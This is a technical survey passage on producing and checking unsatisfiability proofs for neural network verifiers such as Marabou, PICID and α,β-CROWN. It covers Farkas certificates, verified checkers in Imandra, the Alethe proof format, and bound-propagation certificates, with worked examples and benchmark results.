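Marabou now also represents splits differently. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessing step that adds extra variables. For a ReLU, the extra variable is a = f − b, which is never negative. The active phase then corresponds to the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds and adds no equations. This change cut the simplex solver's running time by more than half, and it gives all the vectors in a proof the same length. Rules 2 and 3 also become ordinary linear tightenings, because f = b + a and a ≥ 0 imply f ≥ b.

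### What the checker does

The checker starts at the root and follows each branch down to its leaves, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that apply at the current node. It adds a split's constraints when it enters a child and removes them when it leaves.

| Part of the tree | What the checker confirms | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The equations, bounds and ReLUs match the query | A valid proof about a different query |
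| Inner node | The children are the phases of a ReLU in the query | A case that no child covers |
| Lemma | The vector proves the bound that the lemma starts from, and a permitted rule gives the new bound | A false bound |
| Leaf | The largest possible value of the weighted sum is negative, or the named variable has contradictory bounds | A case that still contains a solution |

If the violation in the toy query is 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, every allowed input is a counterexample, so any accepted proof would be false. If the checker skipped one of these steps, it could accept such a proof:

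- Without the check at the root, the proof could include the bound b1 ≤ 0.5, and the vector (−1, 0, 0) would refute the query.
- Without the check at inner nodes, a split could have the children b1 ≤ 0 and b1 ≥ 5. Both are infeasible, but they miss every counterexample, because b1 always lies between 1 and 4.
- Without the check of lemmas, the root could contain the false lemma b1 ≤ 0, and the vector (−1, 0, 0) would again refute the query.
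- Without the check at leaves, the root could be a leaf with any vector at all.

The checker must also process lemmas in order, so that each one uses only bounds that are already established. Otherwise, a circular proof could derive f1 ≤ 0 from b1 ≤ 0 by rule 4 and b1 ≤ 0 from f1 ≤ 0 by rule 3, even though both bounds are false.

If a proof passes these checks, the query has no counterexample. Suppose there were one. The values the network computes for that input would satisfy all the constraints at the root. At every split, the ReLU would be in one of its two phases, so the values would satisfy the constraints of one child. No lemma could exclude them, because each rule is true of every ReLU. They would therefore satisfy all the constraints of some leaf, but that leaf's Farkas vector proves that no values can.

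In proof mode, Marabou runs its own checker after a "holds" answer. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate checker that reads Marabou's proofs from a file and uses exact arithmetic. This checker can skip checking the lemmas to save time, but the user then has to trust every lemma in the proof.

### Results on ACAS Xu

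Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of them. The proofs for those 113 queries contained more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected only 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, but these were spread over 16 queries. Because a proof is complete only if every leaf passes, the checker fully accepted the proofs for 97 of the 113 queries, and the other 16 (14%) had at least one gap. Most of these 16 queries had only a few failed leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is numerically difficult, for example because some of its equations have very small coefficients.

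A failed leaf may still contain no solution, so Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 to cvc5, an SMT solver, which is a kind of solver that usually calculates without rounding errors. cvc5 found that none of the leaves had a solution, in less than 20 seconds each, so all 113 of Marabou's answers were correct if cvc5 was right.

SMT solvers perform very poorly on whole networks. The leaves of the proof tree were much easier, probably because the splits and tightened bounds had already fixed the phases of many ReLUs. Isac and colleagues suggest using a fast verifier for most of the search and a precise solver for the few parts where rounding causes trouble.

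If cvc5 returns an answer without a proof, a user who accepts the 16 repaired results has to trust cvc5 as well as the checker. Isac and colleagues propose using an SMT solver that produces proofs, so that its proof can replace the faulty vector in the tree.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The time for checking them is less clear. The paper describes it as shorter than the solving time "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean either of two things:

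| Meaning | Checking time for a query that takes 100 seconds to solve |
|---|---|
| Checking takes 66.5% less time than solving | 33.5 seconds |
| Checking takes 66.5% of the solving time | 66.5 seconds |

Under either reading, checking is faster than solving on average, but it adds a third or two thirds to the total time.

In 2025, Isac and colleagues ran the 180 queries again, with limits of 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query. The version of Marabou that keeps every lemma returned "holds" for 82 queries and "violated" for 41, and ran out of memory on the other 57. When Marabou deleted unused lemmas, it returned "holds" for 107 queries and never ran out of memory, although 29 queries timed out. Memory was therefore the main obstacle in the first run. A proof grows with the number of case splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based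 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

In the version that keeps every lemma, solving took 266 seconds on average and checking took 66 seconds. These figures don't resolve the ambiguity in the 2022 paper, because the solving average also includes 39 "violated" queries, which have no proof to check. One query again caused trouble, and depending on the version of Marabou, either its proof failed the check or the program ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability here too.

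### What the proofs left out

Marabou simplifies every query before the search, and in 2022 this preprocessing ran before proof production started. The proof therefore started from the simplified query, and the checker could not detect a mistake in the simplification. If preprocessing wrongly treated a ReLU as inactive, for example, Marabou could produce a valid proof about a different network.

Preprocessing can change the verification query substantially. Wu and colleagues describe a step that repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints. If the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, Marabou replaces the ReLU with a linear equation. It also merges variables that are always equal and removes constant variables.

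Bound propagation alone can find the contradiction in the toy query. If preprocessing settles a query this way, the answer depends entirely on code that the proof does not cover.

Isac and colleagues also had to adapt each of Marabou's bound-tightening modules to record a justification for every new bound. They did not have time to adapt them all, so they switched off the rest for the experiment. This doesn't weaken the proofs, since a module that does not run cannot introduce an error, but it can slow down the search. The reported 5.7% overhead does not measure how much speed Marabou lost without these modules.

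The missing modules matter for larger networks. By 2024, Marabou had seven methods for computing bounds from the structure of the network. By default, it ran a form of bound propagation known as DeepPoly or CROWN every time the search reached a new state.

These methods are harder to justify than the five rules because they replace a ReLU with linear inequalities between its input and output. For example, if b lies between −1 and 1, then f ≤ (b + 1)/2. The five rules can express only bounds on single variables, so a proof would need a new kind of lemma for such inequalities. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed this extension as future work.

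### Marabou's proof mode in 2025 and 2026

The tree structure works for any activation function that consists of finitely many linear pieces. A split then has one child for each piece, and the checker confirms that the children cover them all. Two common examples are:

- Leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two pieces.
- Max pooling returns the largest of several inputs, so it has one piece for each input. With two inputs, one child assumes that the output equals the first, and the other assumes that it equals the second.

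By 2025, Marabou could produce proofs for both. Isac and colleagues trained a small network with 64 ReLUs, 32 leaky ReLUs and 16 max-pooling neurons to classify wines by their chemical composition. They used Marabou to check whether small changes to the input could change the classification. With limits of 2 gigabytes and 2.5 hours per query, the version that keeps every lemma returned "holds" for 163 of 177 queries and "violated" for 12. It ran out of time on one query and out of memory on another.

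Sigmoid and tanh, two common activation functions, do not fit this scheme because their graphs are curved, and no finite number of splits makes them linear. Marabou can use a different method to analyse networks that contain them, but in 2022 Isac and colleagues left proofs for such functions to future work.

Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that proof mode also worked with only some of Marabou's features and did not support solving in parallel.

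Network size also limits its reach. The 2025 evaluation covered the only four VNN-COMP benchmarks that Isac and colleagues considered reasonably within reach, one of them in part. The largest network had seven layers of 250 ReLUs each. Even after Isac and colleagues divided each of its queries into nine simpler ones, the version that keeps every lemma timed out on 81 of these 189 queries, with a limit of five hours for each.

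PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) is a newer verifier that uses Marabou for the arithmetic and a SAT solver for the case splits. It writes its proofs in the SMT format Alethe, and it can divide a query among parallel workers and combine their proofs into one. It supports only ReLU networks so far, and its proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing either.

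## Proof checkers and whether they are proved correct

A checker is also a program, and like a verifier, it can contain bugs or rounding errors that make it accept an invalid certificate. Developers can make a checker more reliable than the verifier by keeping it small, using exact arithmetic, involving people who did not write the verifier, and producing a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates.

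Whether a program can practically be proved correct depends largely on its size. Marabou is a complex library that runs on several platforms, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2025) describes a direct proof of its correctness as close to infeasible. In the paper's own checker, the function that walks through a proof tree has 15 lines, not counting the smaller functions it calls.

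Independent authors matter because two programs by the same people can share a misunderstanding. One of Marabou's rules for f = ReLU(b) derives f ≤ c from b ≤ c if c is positive. Suppose the developers had forgotten the condition on c in both the verifier and the checker. From b ≤ −1, the verifier would derive f ≤ −1, which contradicts f ≥ 0. It would then discard the case, even if the case contained a counterexample, and the checker would accept the step. Trying to formally prove the checker correct would expose the mistake, because the rule is false without the condition.

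### Marabou's own checker

Marabou's checker is part of Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is written in C++ and calculates in floating point. In 2022, Isac and colleagues proposed treating it as trusted code, because its task is simple and it never divides, which makes it numerically more stable.

Avoiding division does not remove rounding errors, however. As the example with the weight ω showed, a floating-point checker that does not track these errors can accept a false proof when rounding drops a small term from a sum.

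In the ACAS Xu experiment, this checker accepted all but 77 leaves, which shows how often two floating-point computations from the same project agree. This agreement is good evidence that gross errors are rare, but weak evidence about errors that Marabou and the checker share. If Marabou misreads a weight from the network file, a checker that receives the query from Marabou will use the same wrong weight.

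### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Imandra is both a functional programming language and a theorem prover. Developers write a program in a subset of OCaml, state theorems about it, and prove them in the same system. The theorems are therefore about the checker's own code rather than a separate mathematical model of it. Imandra's real numbers have unlimited precision, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

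In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had a working checker but had proved only basic linear algebra facts about it. A preprint by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, added a correctness proof for the core, which checks Farkas vectors. The 2025 version completed the proof by covering the traversal of the whole tree.

Earlier proofs of Farkas' lemma in its usual matrix form relied on extensive matrix libraries. Desmartin and colleagues instead used a version for linear polynomials. They write every equation as p(x) = 0 and every bound as q(x) ≥ 0, so x ≤ u becomes u − x ≥ 0 and x ≥ l becomes x − l ≥ 0. A certificate assigns a multiplier to each polynomial, and the multipliers for the bounds cannot be negative. If the weighted sum is a negative constant, the constraints have no solution, by the same argument as for the matrix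 form.

In the toy query with both ReLUs active, the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) combines the equations into −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2. The checker then adds the bounds, with multipliers that cancel all the variables:

- 2·(x1 − 2), from x1 ≥ 2
- 2·(1 − x2), from x2 ≤ 1
- 1·(b2 − 0), from b2 ≥ 0

The total is −4 + 2 = −2, so this case has no solution.

The formal proof of this lemma and its auxiliary lemmas takes nearly 200 lines. Desmartin and colleagues proved only the direction a checker needs, which is that a valid certificate rules out a solution. They also had to prove that the polynomials represent the query correctly, which was harder than it looks because the program finds each bound by its position in a list, whereas Imandra's proofs go through a list one element at a time.

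The checker accepts a split on any ReLU in the query and a split on a single variable into x ≤ k and x ≥ k. Desmartin and colleagues proved that, for both kinds of split, every solution of the parent is also a solution of at least one child. The main theorem, which follows by induction over the tree, is that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, no values satisfy the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints.

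The theorem rules out only false acceptances. A checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy it, so experiments have to show that this checker accepts real proofs.

The theorem also doesn't cover lemmas, the bounds that Marabou derives from a ReLU. The Imandra checker contains code for them, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved that code sound. They describe lemmas as key to verifying larger networks. A user who wants the full guarantee has to run Marabou without lemmas, which usually requires more splits.

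### Running times of the Imandra checker

For their experiments, Desmartin and colleagues switched lemmas off and used two sets of small networks. One set predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths, and the other controls a robot's navigation. The times are averages per query:

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs that Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
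| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking with the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking with the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Proofs that either checker rejected | 0 | 0 |

The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. The verified checker cake_lpr, by contrast, needed only about 1% of the solving time to check the SAT proofs about chessboards. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the Imandra checker mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen to make proofs easier. For example, the checker stores vectors as lists, so it must step through all the earlier entries to reach a later one.

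The experiment included only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which left out 50 of the 506. Both checkers accepted all the others, so the experiment provides no example of a rounding error that misled the C++ checker. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues planned to look for cases where the C++ checker fails and theirs succeeds, but the 2025 results contain none.

The 2023 version also checked lemmas, but that part was not proved correct. On five ACAS Xu queries, it took 120 to 180 times as long as the C++ checker. The slowest query took 37 minutes, compared with 15 seconds in C++. Checking lemmas took about four fifths of the time. A second implementation, which stored only the nonzero entries of each vector, was usually two to three times slower than C++ when it accepted the lemmas without checking them. When it checked them, it was slower than the first implementation, which used lists, and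 one query took more than three hours.

### Alethe, a shared proof format

A verifier can also write proofs in a format that other people's checkers already support, so that users don't have to rely on a checker from the verifier's own developers. Alethe is a standard format for proofs from SMT solvers. An Alethe proof is a list of labelled steps. The first steps state the assumed constraints, and each later step gives a clause, the rule that justifies it and the earlier steps it uses. The proof ends with the empty clause, as in a SAT proof, but its literals can also be equations and inequalities between real numbers.

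Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic takes a clause and one multiplier for each literal. A checker assumes that every literal is false, scales the resulting constraints by the multipliers and adds them. If the variables cancel and leave a false statement such as −2 ≥ 0, at least one literal must be true.

The toy query has a seven-step proof of this kind. E1, E2 and E3 stand for the query's equations x1 − x2 − b1 = 0, −2·f1 − b2 = 0 and f2 − y = 0. E4 is the equation f1 − b1 − a1 = 0, where a1 ≥ 0 is the extra variable that current versions of Marabou use for the first ReLU.

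| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not E1, or not E2, or not E4, or x1 < 2, or x2 > 1, or a1 < 0, or b2 < 0 | Arithmetic with multipliers −2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 2 | b2 < 0 | Step 1 and the query's constraints |
| 3 | not E3, or y < 0.25, or f2 > 0 | Arithmetic with multipliers 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | f2 > 0 | Step 3 and the query's constraints |
| 5 | b2 ≥ 0, or f2 ≤ 0 | Definition of the second ReLU |
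| 6 | b2 ≥ 0 | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Empty | Steps 2 and 6 |

In step 1, the first three multipliers combine the equations into −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1. The other four add the bounds, which cancels all the variables and leaves −2. Step 2 removes the literals that contradict the query's constraints. Only the literal saying that b2 is negative remains, so the second ReLU cannot be active.

### How PICID writes Alethe proofs

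Marabou's vector contains only the multipliers for the equations, so PICID has to add those for the bounds to write an arithmetic step. Isac and colleagues compute the bound multipliers with an arbitrary-precision library, although the rest of Marabou uses floating point. So the multipliers in the step cancel all the variables exactly, even if the vector contains small errors.

PICID's SAT solver, CaDiCaL, records its reasoning as LRAT steps, which PICID translates directly into Alethe. These steps prove that the cases cover every combination of phases, so the proof doesn't need a separate tree of splits.

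PICID also needs no special rules for lemmas. It states each ReLU as a constraint (if b ≥ 0 then f = b, and otherwise f ≤ 0) and derives every lemma from it with general steps for logic and arithmetic. A user of Marabou's own checker, by contrast, has to trust its fixed list of rules. If Marabou used a false rule, such as the one with the missing condition, PICID's derivation would fail.

The constraint is slightly weaker than the ReLU because it allows f to be negative when b is negative. The query adds the bound f ≥ 0 separately. Even without that bound, a proof of "holds" would be valid for the real network, since every value a ReLU can produce satisfies the constraint.

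### Learning clauses from proofs

PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. When Marabou refutes a case, its Farkas vector determines which bounds the contradiction depends on. Some of these bounds come from the original query and always apply, and others come from splits. PICID collects the splits and learns a clause that rules out applying them all at once. If the vector uses a lemma's bound, PICID analyses the lemma's own vector in the same way.

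Suppose that, on the toy query, PICID first assumes that the first ReLU is active and then that the second is inactive. Marabou finds a contradiction between f2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.25. This contradiction depends only on the second split, so PICID learns a clause saying that the second ReLU must be active, regardless of the first. With the second ReLU active, Marabou finds the contradiction from step 1 of the table. This also depends only on the split on the second ReLU, so PICID learns a clause saying that it must be inactive. The two clauses contradict each other and the search ends. PICID never examines the case where the first ReLU is inactive, which a plain search in the same order would have to refute separately.

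PICID derives each learned clause from a proof, so the clause already has one. It writes a lemma to the file only if a clause depends on that lemma. Some earlier verifiers also learned clauses, but they either used simple ones or had to solve further problems to find out which splits mattered.

### How often Carcara accepted PICID's proofs

Carcara checks Alethe proofs using arbitrary-precision arithmetic. It has not been formally proved correct. It is independent of PICID, although Isac and colleagues thank two of Carcara's developers for their advice. For a network query, Carcara checks the proof against a file in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers.

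Carcara classifies a proof as valid if every step is correct, invalid if a step is wrong, and having holes if it contains steps that the verifier marked as unproven. PICID writes a hole when a vector fails Marabou's check, so that another solver can try to prove that step.

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four VNN-COMP benchmarks, with a limit of 30 or 90 minutes per query. The table shows the results on a single processor core, with average times over the queries for which PICID returned "holds" (solving) and over the proofs checked (checking):

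| | ACAS Xu | CERSYVE | SAFENLP | MNIST_FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 180 | 20 | 1,080 | 540 |
| "Holds" answers | 95 | 8 | 246 | 209 |
| Valid proofs | 94 | 5 | 200 | 201 |
| Proofs with holes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid proofs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No proof | 0 | 0 | 46 | 8 |
| Solving | 631 s | 128 s | 165 s | 367 s |
| Checking | 503 s | 45 s | 67 s | 18 s |

Carcara fully accepted 500 of the 504 proofs (99.2%). PICID produced no proof for another 54 queries because Marabou's preprocessing settled them. Only about 90% of the "holds" answers therefore had a complete proof.

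The few failures show why the checks are useful. Carcara rejected two CERSYVE proofs outright. PICID writes a Farkas vector into a proof only after the vector passes Marabou's check, so if the wrong steps came from these vectors, Marabou's arithmetic missed errors that Carcara's caught. On another CERSYVE query, PICID wrongly returned "holds", while Marabou on its own had returned "violated". PICID's proof had holes, which mark the parts of the search where the error could lie. A user who ignored them would have accepted a false claim of safety.

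Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs but doesn't use the SAT solver. On the queries that all the compared methods solved, PICID found "holds" answers 2.3 to 5 times faster on average, and Carcara checked PICID's proofs about three to six times faster. Clause learning is probably one reason, but the experiment does not isolate its effect because PICID also chooses its splits differently. The SMT solver cvc5, which can also produce Alethe proofs, did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

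With 16 cores, PICID returned "holds" for 598 queries instead of 558, but the average checking time for ACAS Xu doubled to 1,014 seconds, and 11 of the 110 proofs exceeded Carcara's time or memory limits. Isac and colleagues suspect that the proofs contain redundant work because the parallel workers do not share clauses. They report no proof sizes.

The verifier NeuralSAT solved more queries than PICID. On ACAS Xu it returned "holds" 135 times, in 76 seconds on average. Its proofs leave out more detail, and its checker fills the gaps by calling a floating-point MILP solver. This checker accepted 58 proofs, taking an average of 47 minutes each, compared with 94 for PICID on a single core.

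### Rebuilding a proof in Isabelle or Rocq

Carcara itself could contain a bug. Checking the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) can reduce this risk, because these systems accept a theorem only after a small core program, the kernel, has checked every inference. Isabelle can translate each step of an SMT proof into inferences for its kernel. SMTCoq, a plug-in for Rocq, instead runs a checker that its developers proved correct in Rocq. In both cases, an error in the code that reads or translates the steps can make the attempt fail, but it cannot make the proof assistant accept a false theorem.

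Isac and colleagues checked PICID's proofs only with Carcara. It is unclear whether a proof assistant could handle the proofs that took Carcara several minutes, since rebuilding a proof usually takes longer than checking it directly. They wrote in an early version of the PICID paper that the Imandra checker was, to their knowledge, the only formally verified one for such proofs.

### What each method still requires the user to trust

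| | Marabou's checker | Imandra checker | Carcara | Isabelle or Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Marabou's code for reading the query | Code that reads Marabou's JSON file | Code that reads the SMT-LIB and Alethe files | Code that turns the query into a theorem |
| Checking code | C++ without a formal proof | Proved correct, except for lemmas | No formal proof, separate developers | Covered by the kernel |
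| Arithmetic | Floating point | Zarith, an exact OCaml library | Arbitrary-precision library | Exact, within the prover |
| Compiler | C++ compiler | Imandra's translator to OCaml and the OCaml compiler | Carcara's compiler | Compiler for the prover |
| Prover | None | Imandra | None | The kernel |
| Statement of the query | Simplified query from Marabou | Simplified query in the proof file | SMT-LIB version of the simplified query | SMT-LIB version of the simplified query |

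If a parsing error makes an otherwise correct checker misread the certificate, the checker may reject a valid proof, but anything it accepts is still a proof of the query it read. Misreading the query is more dangerous, because the checker may then accept a valid proof about a different network.

Marabou writes the query and the proof to a single file, which the Imandra checker reads. The theorem guarantees that the equations, bounds and ReLUs in that file have no solution, but not that they describe the engineer's network. PICID's SMT-LIB file is easier to inspect, because many programs can read that public language. But the file describes the query after Marabou has simplified it, so a user cannot simply replace the file with an independent translation of the original network.

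Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem by connecting it to Vehicle, a language for writing requirements about neural networks, through a translation that is itself proved correct.

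## Certificates for branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs

Marabou can certify its answers because its simplex solver produces multipliers while solving. The top four verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, work differently, and all ran on a machine with a GPU. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network for many subqueries at once, and Ladner and colleagues list it as using 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. It has no simplex table from which to copy a Farkas vector, but its bounds depend on numbers that can be set freely within simple limits, and those numbers can serve as a certificate.

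### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Suppose f = ReLU(b) and the verifier knows that b lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, f equals b, and if u is at most 0, f is 0. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, which means that the bounds do not fix its phase. The verifier then replaces the ReLU with two straight lines:

- The upper line is f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l). It joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph lies on or below it between l and u.
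- The lower line is f ≥ α·b, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Since f is at least b and also at least 0, it is at least any weighted average of the two.

For b between −1 and 1, the upper line is (b + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αb for any α from 0 to 1.

To find a lower bound on an output, the verifier starts with the output's formula and works back until only the inputs remain in it. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step for inputs that each have their own range. The smallest value uses the lower limit of every input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of every input with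 a negative one. For example, 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 1 with both inputs between 0 and 1 is smallest at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where it equals −2.

If the resulting bound is too weak, the verifier splits the query and repeats the calculation for each part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

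### Choosing the lower slopes

Consider the network y = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, with the property y ≥ −0.25. The two terms cancel for positive x and are both 0 for negative x, so the output is always 0 and the property holds.

The first ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with α·x. The input of the second ReLU lies between −2 and 2, so its upper line is (2x + 2)/2 = x + 1. Together they give

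y ≥ α·x − 0.5·(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)·x − 0.5.

Over the allowed inputs, the right-hand side can be as low as −0.5 − |α − 0.5|. The best slope is 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.5. That is below −0.25, so the verifier has to split.

It splits on the second ReLU. In the active case, ReLU(2x) equals 2x, so y ≥ α·x − x. In the inactive case, ReLU(2x) is 0, so y ≥ α·x. The table shows the lower bound on y for three slopes:

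| Slope for the first ReLU | No split | Second ReLU active | Second ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A slope of 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive case gives a bound of 0 in both, which proves the property. No single slope works for both cases, so the verifier has to choose slopes separately for each. α-CROWN, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope and adjusts the slopes to raise it.

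### Multipliers for the splits

A split also adds a constraint, which the calculation so far leaves out. For example, if the verifier splits on the ReLU in the network y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, then y equals x in the active case. The minimum of x over the whole input range is −1, although the active case contains only inputs with x ≥ 0.

Here the verifier could simply shrink the input range. That rarely works for a ReLU deep in a network, because its input depends on many inputs of the network at once. β-CROWN instead adds the split constraint to the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. In the active case, β·x is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the expression:

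y ≥ x − β·x = (1 − β)·x.

| Multiplier β | Bound on y in the active case |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

All four bounds are valid, and β = 1 gives the best one. When a ReLU is inactive, its input b is at most 0, so the verifier adds β·b instead of subtracting it. By linear programming duality, the β multipliers play the same role as the entries of a Farkas vector.

### Why the choices can serve as a certificate

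No substitution in this calculation raises the expression at any point of the case. The final number is therefore a valid lower bound for any slopes between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multipliers, however the verifier found them, provided that the ranges used for the upper lines are correct. If a bug in the gradient ascent produces a slope of 0.3 where 0.9 would have been better, the bound is weaker but still valid.

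A certificate for y = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x) consists of the split on the second ReLU, the slope 1 for the active case and the slope 0 for the inactive case. The checker confirms that both slopes are between 0 and 1, repeats the substitutions and compares the two results with −0.25. It needs no gradients or GPU. If it uses exact fractions, the correctness of the answer no longer depends on the verifier's 32-bit arithmetic.

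The slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), often has no exact floating-point value. For example, it is 1/3 when l = −2 and u = 1. The checker can compute the fraction itself, or it can accept any line that is high enough at both ends. The line 0.334·b + 0.668 is high enough because it equals 0 at b = −2 and 1.002 at b = 1.

Rounding a slope can still lose a proof when the margin is small. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduce NeuralSAT with this network:

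- x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = −x3 + x4 − 1

The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, and the property is y ≤ 0. NeuralSAT first derives y ≤ 1, then splits on the second ReLU and finishes in its fourth iteration. The split is unnecessary if the lower line for x3 has a well-chosen slope. Proving the property requires an upper bound on y, so the proof replaces x4 with its upper line, (x1 + x2 + 3)/3, and x3 with a lower line. With a slope of 2/3 for the lower line, the x2 terms cancel, leaving y ≤ (2/3)·x1 − 2/3. This is at most 0 because x1 ≤ 1, so the slope 2/3 is the only number needed to prove the property.

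The slope 2/3 has no exact floating-point value. The nearest single-precision number is slightly larger and gives an exact bound of about 0.00000001, so an exact checker would reject this certificate even though the property is true. If the verifier splits on the second ReLU, a slope of 1 gives y ≤ −0.5 in the active case and a slope of 0 gives y ≤ −1 in the inactive case. These margins are far larger than any rounding error in the slopes. A verifier meant to produce checkable answers may do better to continue splitting until it has some margin.

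### What a complete certificate contains

A real query needs more than slopes and multipliers:

| Item | What the verifier records | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Split tree | The ReLU or input that each split divides | Confirms that the parts cover the whole case |
| Lower slopes | A number for each unstable ReLU in each bound | Confirms that it is between 0 and 1 and recomputes the bound |
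| Split multipliers | A number for each split in each leaf | Confirms that it is not negative and includes the constraint |
| Intermediate bounds | The range of each ReLU's input, with its own slopes and multipliers | Recomputes the ranges from the first layer to the last |
| Cutting planes | The extra inequality, its multiplier and a proof | Checks the proof before using the inequality |
| Learned clauses | The forbidden combination of phases and a proof | Checks that the combination contains no counterexample |

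The first three items are easy to check. Each of the other three needs a proof of its own.

**Intermediate bounds.** The lower line is valid for any input, but the upper line is valid only between l and u. If the verifier uses a false range, the checker can accept a false result. For example, the property y ≥ −0.25 is false for y = −ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, because the minimum of y is −1. If the certificate claims that x is at most 0.1, the upper line is (x + 1)/11. Its maximum over the real input range is about 0.18, which gives the false bound y ≥ −0.18 and so appears to prove the property.

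This error is obvious because x is the network's input. For a ReLU in a later layer, the checker has to recompute the range by the same backward substitution, and each end of the range can have its own slopes. In a network with four layers of 100 unstable ReLUs, a bound on the output uses 400 slopes. Separate slopes for both ends of every intermediate range would total 120,000.

A certificate can save work by proving the ranges once for the whole query, because they remain valid after any split. Ranges that the verifier tightened after a split are valid only below that split, like Marabou's lemmas. But the whole-query ranges may be too loose to complete the proof. According to the α,β-CROWN team's slides for *Clip and Verify*, intermediate bounds strongly affect the final result, and tightening them efficiently is difficult for leading verifiers.

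A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but the linear bounds do not imply. Davis and Wu (2026) explain in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* how α,β-CROWN turns a refuted case into a BICCOS cut. Each ReLU has a variable r that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if inactive, though the relaxed problem also allows values in between. If the case "ReLUs 1 and 2 active, ReLU 3 inactive" contains no counterexample, the cut is r1 + r2 − r3 ≤ 1. Among whole-number values, only the refuted combination violates it.

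A small network shows how a cut can help:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.6) + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.6), with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

The property is y ≤ 0.5. Both ReLU inputs lie between −1.6 and 0.4, and the two upper lines add up to 0.4·x1 + 0.2, which can reach 0.6, so they don't prove the property. But the two ReLUs cannot both be active, because x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.6 together imply x1 ≥ 1.1, and x1 is at most 1. This justifies the cut r1 + r2 ≤ 1. The output of each ReLU is at most 0.4·r, as in the MILP encoding that MIPVerify uses, so y ≤ 0.4·(r1 + r2) ≤ 0.4, which proves the property without a split.

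To check this, a program needs the refutation of the both-active case and the cut's multiplier, 0.4. If the verifier used an earlier cut to refute a case, that cut must come first in the certificate, just as Marabou's lemmas must be in order.

**Learned clauses.** A learned clause forbids a combination of phases, so it is logically equivalent to a BICCOS cut. Davis and Wu derive additional clauses by fixing the phase of one ReLU at a time, running a quick bound calculation and recording any other ReLUs whose phases this determines. In the last example, fixing the first ReLU as active forces x2 to be at least 0.6, which makes the second ReLU inactive. They collect these implications in a graph and pass them to a SAT solver, which uses them to rule out cases.

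They also use the graph to shorten cuts. A cut taken from a refuted case includes every split on the path to it, although usually only some of them matter. A shorter cut applies to more cases. With these methods, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved the property for up to 34% more queries.

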